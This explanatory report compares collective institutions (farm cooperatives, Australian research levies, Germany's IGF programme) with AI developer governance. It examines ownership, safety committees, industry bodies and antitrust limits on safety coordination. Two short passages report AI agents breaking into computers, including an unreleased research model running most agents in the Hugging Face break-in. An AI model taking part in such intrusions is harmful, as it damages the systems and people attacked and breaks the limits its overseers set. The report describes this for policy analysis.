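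About 90% of non-members in places with a cooperative said they benefited from it in some way. Among cooperatives that supplied fertiliser to members, 72% also supplied non-members, but only 2.5% of those that bought members' crops also bought from non-members. Poorer households therefore gained mainly from services that a cooperative could extend cheaply to non-members. They gained less than richer neighbours even from these services, because a small farm needs little fertiliser.

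The pattern extends beyond Ethiopia. Using national surveys from ten countries, *Five Stylized Facts about Producer Organizations & Rural Development* found that people in households headed by women were about four percentage points less likely to belong to a producer organisation. In most of the six African countries with community-level data, fewer than 40% of communities had one, which left many farmers with none to join.

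In Peru, members' farm incomes were about 1.7 to 3.1 times those of non-members with similar recorded characteristics, depending on how finely the analysis adjusted for location. Such a large gap is hard to explain by membership alone, given the modest price gains in Ethiopia. Already prosperous farmers were probably more likely to join, and the study includes a warning against reading the result as causal.

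### A randomised trial in Uganda

*Strengthening producer organizations to increase market access of smallholder farmers in Uganda* (Hill, Maruyama and colleagues, 2021) had a more credible comparison group because it used a randomised trial. It investigated why so few farmers sold through their organisations. One likely reason was slow payment. Group sales often involve long delays, and members frequently deal with local traders on their own instead (*Strengthening Producer Organizations to unleash productive potential of smallholder farmers in Uganda*). A farmer who has to pay school fees at harvest time may accept a trader's lower price to get the money that day.

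The researchers tested two remedies, paying farmers cash on delivery and giving them information about the group's sales. Cash made members more likely to sell through the group, and the larger volume seems to have helped groups get higher prices. The information had no significant effect, though it was a reasonable way to address any distrust of the group's leaders. The results cover only sales by existing members, so they do not show whether poorer farmers outside the groups would have gained.

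### Two ways to fail

The Ethiopian cooperatives often failed to reach poor farmers, while the sales information in Uganda reached farmers but did not help them much. An invented example shows why it matters to tell these failures apart. A government pays two cooperatives in different valleys, each to help the 100 smallest farms in its own valley.

The first cooperative asks its active members, mostly larger growers, what they need, and they correctly say a grain store. The cooperative builds one and charges a fee that few small farms can afford. The second cooperative signs up nearly all the small farms and sends them a monthly bulletin of grain prices, although most have to sell at harvest because they need cash.

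| | Grain store | Price bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cooperative identify a real need? | Yes, that of its active members | No, except for a few farms |
| Small farms reached, out of 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Small farms that gained | 5 | 5 |

Both programmes help five farms, but they need different fixes. The first cooperative could lower its fee, or the government could find another way to reach small farms. The second cooperative should keep its list of farms and change the service.

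Common ways of evaluating programmes would each hide one of these failures. A satisfaction survey would make the grain store look excellent, because everyone who used it gained. A count of participants would make the bulletin look better. An evaluator has to start with a list of the people the programme was meant to help, then check how many it reached and how many of them benefited.

An association of AI developers could fail by sending useful warnings only to its members or by sending hospitals benchmark scores they cannot use.

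### Australia's matched levies

A single wheat grower has little reason to pay for research on a variety that every other grower could plant. Australia deals with this through compulsory levies, which the buyer usually deducts when a farmer sells produce. The money goes to 15 rural research and development corporations, most of which serve one industry, such as grain or wool. The federal government matches their research spending dollar for dollar, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. *Rural research and development corporations* (2011), by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated the combined investment at about A$490 million a year.

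Some of the corporations are statutory bodies and others are industry-owned companies. A statutory corporation prepares a five-year plan, consults the growers' organisations that the law recognises, and takes account of the government's research priorities. Grain Producers Australia's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Inquiry into Rural Research and Development Corporations* (2010) describes how one recognised organisation emerged from two industry roundtables in 2009 and 2010. Growers who attend such meetings probably have more influence than those who only pay the levy. At Australian Wool Innovation, an industry-owned company, producers who pay more in levies get more votes. This is fair to the largest contributors, but it lets them outvote small producers who have different problems.

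The Productivity Commission found that because producers share the cost in this system, public money is less likely to go to research of little practical value, and farmers adopt the results faster and more widely. But it found that the government was paying too much for research that producers had good financial reasons to fund on their own, and that the system served broader rural needs badly.

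Both problems can arise from the same matching rule. In an invented example, one project costs $1 million and would earn growers $3 million. They would pay for it alone, so the government's half mainly reduces their bill. Another project also costs $1 million, and would bring growers $400,000 and the rest of the country $2 million through cleaner rivers. This project is well worth doing, but growers would lose $100,000 even after the government paid half, so they have no financial reason to choose it.

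The Productivity Commission therefore proposed a new body, Rural Research Australia, to fund the broader research, while nearly all the other corporations concentrated on their own industries. It also wanted to halve the limit on matching public funding over ten years. When the plan to cut matching appeared in the Commission's draft, John Mullen, an economist at Charles Sturt University, called it a risky experiment based on little evidence. In the university's *Productivity Commission threatens rural research*, he estimated that it would cut public support by about $75 million a year. His caution was reasonable because farm research can take many years to produce benefits, so the damage from a bad cut would appear slowly.

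The inquiry drew 295 submissions, according to the Australian Government's *Preliminary response* (2011). The government kept the limit on matching at 0.5% and did not create Rural Research Australia. A 2013 law extended matching to voluntary contributions across the system, which gave industries another way to attract public money. After further reviews, the corporations founded Agricultural Innovation Australia in 2020 to work on problems shared by several industries. This fills part of the gap, but the corporations own it, whereas the Commission had wanted a separate public sponsor.

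A compulsory levy on AI developers would raise the same problem if they controlled the spending, so research on harm to outsiders would need a separate budget.

### Germany's collective industrial research

Germany has supported collective research for industry since 1954 through the Industrielle Gemeinschaftsforschung (IGF) programme. It pays for "pre-competitive" research, which produces knowledge that many firms can use before any of them develops a product. The federal economics ministry funds the programme, so firms do not pay a compulsory levy. *Erweiterte Erfolgskontrolle des Programms zur Förderung der Industriellen Gemeinschaftsforschung* (Kind, Ehrenberg-Silies and colleagues, 2013) describes it as open to any topic, practical and organised by industry. It is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, which often cannot afford their own research.

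An industry research association collects ideas from firms and proposes a project, which a research institute usually carries out. Outside experts review the proposal before the ministry funds it. A committee that includes company representatives then follows the work and can tell the researchers whether the results would be useful in a factory. The results are meant for the whole industry, so firms that did not sit on the committee can use them too.

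That last step is the difficult one, because a small firm without researchers may never hear of a result or may lack the staff to apply it. *Das Programm zur Förderung der Industriellen Gemeinschaftsforschung*, an early evaluation by the economic research institute RWI and a partner, concentrated on this problem. RWI and its partner examined 78 projects that had ended in 2004 or 2005, interviewed staff at the associations and institutes, surveyed companies in 2006, and identified ways to improve the transfer of results to firms.

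The consultancy Kienbaum later evaluated the programme for the ministry. UdZ's *Industrielle Gemeinschaftsforschung* (2022), an article in the magazine of a research institute in Aachen, presents the evaluation as confirmation that the programme works. The federation of the research associations, AiF (2022), reported that 4% of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed had recruited young academics from IGF projects, and that 15% of research institutions had registered patents, trademarks or similar rights in connection with projects. These are useful by-products, but neither figure measures how many small firms improved a product or process, or whether those firms had already been on a project committee.

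Under a heading about small firms' growing need for research, AiF also pointed out that applications had risen considerably while the budget had not. But the associations submit the applications and the institutes receive much of the money, so the rise could reflect the institutes' need for funding as well as demand from firms.

For decades AiF also administered the programme, although its own members were the associations applying for grants. The ministry made the funding decisions, which limited the conflict of interest. DLR Projektträger (2024), the part of the German Aerospace Center that manages public funding programmes, reports that it won the IGF contract in 2023. The word "won" suggests a competitive award, but a competition would not explain why the ministry preferred a new administrator. The change is not evidence that AiF had favoured anyone.

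The change did separate the administration of grants from the federation of applicants, while industry associations went on proposing the research. The new administrator, DLR Projektträger, has its own interest because it earns income by running such programmes. Its paper on public support for smaller firms uses IGF as one of two practical examples (DLR Projektträger, 2026). But it does not belong to the associations whose applications it handles.

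## Few owners, shared investors and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum has six members and SAFA has three founders, while an Ethiopian grain cooperative often has hundreds of members and FINRA has thousands. The small number of developers is one kind of concentration. Another is control of a developer by one person or a small group, whoever else owns shares. Several developers also share investors or suppliers, and some own stakes in others (cross-holdings).

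A developer's influence over an industry body, a founder's control of his company, and rivals' shared investors each need a different remedy. Admitting more members to the body would reduce any one developer's influence, but a founder could still replace his own company's directors. Independent directors might restrain the founder but would not stop two rivals from having the same investor.

### Who owns and controls the developers

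Two of the largest developers sold shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic followed in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

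| Developer | Date of figures | Main holders | Who controls the votes | Links to other developers | Trust or foundation with power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, staff and other investors the rest | The foundation, which appoints and can remove directors | Microsoft and Amazon have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI Foundation |
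| Anthropic | November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Seven co-founders hold most of the general vote, but a trust elects most directors | Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | Public shareholders and the two founders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Owns shares in Anthropic and has invested in SpaceX | None |
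| Meta | 2025 | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | No large stake known in either direction | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Before the June 2026 offering | Elon Musk about 42% | Musk, with more than three-quarters of the votes | Google has invested; SpaceX supplies computing capacity to Anthropic | None |

OpenAI published its ownership percentages when it restructured, but has since diluted them by selling new shares, including to Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their annual filings, and Musk's come from licensing filings that SpaceX made before its offering. Anthropic described its use of SpaceX's data centres in a funding announcement that the investor GIC published.

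Anthropic separates ownership from control more elaborately than the others. Its *S-1*, the registration document it filed in October, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company, and any four of them can decide how to vote it, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder has another 1.6% of the vote through ordinary shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together they can cast about 61%.

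But the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, and a contract capped Google's stake at 15%, as Fortune (2026) reported before the offering. Their influence comes mainly from their business with the company. Customers who bought through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether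 or not it uses the capacity. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that conflicts of interest with these partners are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has put pressure on the company.

The spending commitments could discourage caution even if no supplier interferes. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month. If Anthropic stopped training a model for a month because of a worrying test result, it would still owe most of that money. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, which makes a pause more affordable. Going public has also made the company describe its risks and conflicts under securities law, with penalties for misleading investors, whereas the Forum cannot make a member disclose anything.

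### What small numbers change

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier than large ones to pay for something that benefits every member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared testing laboratory costs $60 million and is worth $120 million to the industry. If there are three equal developers, each gains $40 million, so any two would come out ahead by splitting the cost. If there are 30, each gains $4 million, so at least 16 must split the cost to come out ahead.

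Companies can also check one another more easily when there are few of them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, with each promising not to keep the other's data. Two companies need only one such contract, but 30 would need 435 to cover every pair. But the proposed agreement covers only models already on sale. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, an unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

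The disadvantage is that each member can obstruct the rest. Suppose SAFA's three founders are negotiating a compulsory testing period before release, and would accept at most 40, 25 and 5 days. If they must all agree, the period will be 5 days. A majority vote could set it at 25, but the company that least wants to be tested might then leave, and SAFA would lose its influence over it.

Expulsion is damaging for the same reason. FINRA loses little when it expels a firm. If the Forum expelled a member, it would lose that company's warnings about jailbreaks and attacks and, assuming members pay equal fees, a sixth of its revenue. The other members would be less safe, so they have good reason to tolerate a breach, and a member considering one knows this.

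A few funders can also set the agenda without voting anything down. When three companies provide the budget, a research proposal that two of them dislike may never reach a vote, and an annual report would not show it.

### A safety committee under a controlling owner

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to set up independent board committees on safety. At a company whose founder holds 61% of the votes, such a committee might side with engineers who want two more months of tests over a founder who wants to release the model. As a shareholder, the founder could not simply cancel that decision. But he could replace the committee's members at the next annual meeting, or sooner if the company's charter allows it, and they would know this before they voted.

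Stock-exchange rules do not ensure that directors are independent of a controlling owner. They mostly define an independent director as one without significant financial or family ties to the company, so a director whom the controlling owner chose can still qualify. A company with a controlling holder can also opt out of some requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic, which counts as controlled because of its trust, has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

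Anthropic's founders have less power over a safety committee than Zuckerberg has at Meta, because they cannot replace the four directors the trust elects. The company's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

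At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release under terms the company accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. But when those terms took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, who supervise the company, also sat on the company's own board.

OpenAI's history shows that formal control may count for little in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had no vote on the board but had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but any committee that opposes a popular chief executive could face the same pressure from staff and a major investor.

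Managers find it harder to override a safety committee if outsiders learn of the disagreement. American listed companies already have to disclose when a director resigns over a dispute about the company's operations or policies. This now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX as well as Alphabet and Meta, but not to OpenAI while it remains private. A similar duty to tell a regulator whenever managers reject a safety committee's advice would take effect before anyone had to resign.

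### Six members and four votes

Shared investors could matter most inside an industry body. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, and all three companies are among the Forum's six members. Suppose each member has one vote and a decision needs four, a threshold chosen only for illustration. If the three voted together, they could block any decision and would need only one more vote to pass one.

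Microsoft has also bought Anthropic shares, which adds a fourth member to the group.

| Members voting together | Votes | Could they block a decision? | Further votes needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 1 | No | 3 |
| Amazon, Google and Anthropic | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft | 4 | Yes | None |

Voting together gives members a large advantage. If every member decided by tossing a coin, a member acting alone would get the result it wanted about 66% of the time. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic all followed a single coin toss, they would get their way about 94% of the time. Companies do not vote at random, but the calculation shows how much weight three coordinated votes can have without a formal majority.

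Investment links do not prove that companies vote together. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and their Anthropic shares give them no right to instruct its representative at the Forum. A stake reduces the rivalry only in proportion to its size. Suppose a strict standard would cost Anthropic $1 billion in value but bring Google $300 million in new business. Google would lose $134 million through its 13.4% stake but still gain $166 million overall, so it would have a financial reason to vote against Anthropic.

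Investors' stakes also give them a reason to prevent accidents. Lichtenberg estimates that, at the offer price, Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. An accident that cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth would cost them roughly $32 billion and $29 billion on paper. Both should therefore want somebody to inspect Anthropic carefully, but they would have an equally strong reason to keep bad news private, as reactor owners did after Three Mile Island.

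Requiring members to abstain when they own part of the company under discussion would not work well in a body this small. On a complaint about Anthropic, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all have to abstain, leaving OpenAI and Meta to decide. Both compete with Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon also invest in OpenAI. Giving seats to people from outside the industry would do more to reduce the influence of these ownership ties, as long as the member companies did not choose those people.

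### What happened when reactors changed hands

Concentrated ownership need not make an industry less safe, and nuclear power provides some of the best evidence. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. They found that deregulation and consolidation together were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service.

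Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in the safety records of reactors that changed hands with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. Her measures included workers' radiation exposure and events that could have led to an accident. Safety did not deteriorate after the transfers, and on some measures it improved.

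A likely reason is that a company selling electricity at market prices loses revenue whenever its reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents. A company with many reactors can also move experienced staff and good procedures between plants.

The study does not isolate the effect of consolidation, because many reactors got a new owner, a larger parent company and a stronger profit motive at about the same time. Minor events and radiation doses are also imperfect guides to the risk of a meltdown. Every reactor in the comparison remained subject to NRC inspections and INPO's peer reviews, so the results are reassuring about concentrated ownership under strong supervision. Frontier AI does not yet have such supervision. A developer's profit motive may also do less for safety than a reactor owner's, because outsiders bear most of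 the harm when AI agents break into computers.

### What competitors may agree on

When a few competitors meet to discuss safety, they can also use the meeting to limit competition. The main American law on agreements between competitors, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any benefits. They judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

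Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before further development. He also suggested coordinated limits on computing power, how companies carry out training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such a "pacing agreement" as a restriction on output.

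A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, refusing to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers that agreed to delay their models would probably have to show more than that racing is dangerous.

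The risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Activity | Risk under competition law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals about an attack or a jailbreak | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal business plans |
| Developing safety tests together | Usually low | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
| Setting a common safety standard | Moderate | A standard can keep out competitors that cannot afford to meet it |
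| Agreeing on checkpoints that a model must pass before release | High | The agreement affects what each company can sell and when |
| Agreeing to limit training or delay releases | Highest | It may count as a bare restriction on output |

A commentary on Mondaq similarly distinguishes sharing vulnerabilities from coordinating releases. According to the commentary, each company remains free to slow its own development. Using embedded evaluators does not require an agreement between competitors either. Competitors may also lobby jointly for a law that would slow everyone down, because American courts generally protect petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

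The danger remains when competitors pass information through an association. Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers, recently settled a federal case over claims that its reports had helped them raise prices and cut output, according to a comment by the American Action Forum. In cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts have focused on whether the software pools competitors' private information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). A SAFA laboratory could reduce the risk by telling other members only whether a model passed and what fault they should look for. It would not need to reveal how capable the model was or when its developer planned to release it.

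The same law could apply to the stakes that developers hold in one another. As FTC chair, Lina Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments, and Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. The Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments but dropped the request in March 2025.

### Protection that already exists

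In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covered technical details, such as signs of an intrusion and defensive measures, and not prices, output or strategic plans. Most of what the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers would fit that description, but a useful warning that reveals what an unreleased model can do fits less well.

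A group of companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. SAFA's founders could submit their membership rules, the information they would exchange and the safeguards around it. A favourable letter would give them some reassurance, but it would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the damage suffered.

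The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984, gives stronger protection to joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. The act could cover a joint project on detecting deception in models, but it generally excludes promises that restrict the partners' other research, so it probably would not cover a promise to stop training larger models.

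The act also protects bodies that develop standards if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. SAFA might not qualify if only its three founders could vote. Even if it did, this part of the act would limit damages against SAFA but not against the companies taking part. Opening the process to small developers and outside experts would therefore improve SAFA's legal position and its credibility.

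Competitors now have less general guidance on working together. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated on technologies including AI, according to the American Action Forum. According to DLA Piper (2026), they had already withdrawn health care policy statements in which they promised not to challenge certain exchanges of information. Companies in other industries had relied on those statements too. In early 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines.

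The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share through the Forum about the copying of their models. When asked about this cooperation, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said only that it was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

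### The dispute over an exemption

An antitrust exemption would go further than guidance by shielding an agreement among competitors from the law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

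The case for an antitrust exemption starts with competitive pressure. A developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that does not, so each company may move faster than it would if it could trust the others to wait. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Guidance from antitrust agencies would only partly remove this fear, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

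Supporters disagree about how much protection is needed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats, or that the agencies could simply confirm that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

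Four current and former enforcers replied in September, and none of them supported a special exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspected that companies wanted new rules that would burden their competitors and a legal shield for themselves.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He said that frontier laboratories with concerns "would get a meeting".
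- Khan wrote that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

SAFA may develop as Ferguson suspects. Its founders could write a standard that suits their own models, persuade legislators to make it compulsory, and then use an exemption to limit how quickly anyone improves on those models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But a commercial motive is not evidence that the race is safe, and Ferguson's objection leaves open how competitors could slow down together if they had to.

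Kanter's answer is persuasive for threat sharing and joint testing, but less so for pacing. If the Sherman Act prohibits an agreement to delay models, developers cannot make one just because officials are sympathetic to safety. Woodward's offer was useful, but the companies had been slow to take it up. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no laboratory had asked his office for a meeting when he spoke, five days after Amodei's essay.

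Most of the specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance or business review letters would help. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another said antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against competition because they have neither the authority nor the expertise to do so. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not present them as a representative survey.

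There are so few developers that an agreement among three or four companies could slow frontier AI development considerably. Such an agreement might therefore work, but it might also do a great deal of economic harm. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says it wants legal protection to depend partly on the participants' market power and the concentration of the industry. That would help the start-ups the firm invests in, but it could deny protection to the companies whose cooperation matters most for frontier safety.

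A narrower arrangement would let a public agency set the limit. Each developer could give the agency its test results in confidence, and the agency could order all of them to delay any model that failed. Developers would then obey a rule instead of negotiating one with their competitors. The agency would need legal authority and enough expertise to judge the results, which no American agency yet has for frontier models in general.

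According to the September reports, the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. As of early December, there was no public sign that either agency had issued guidance on AI safety.
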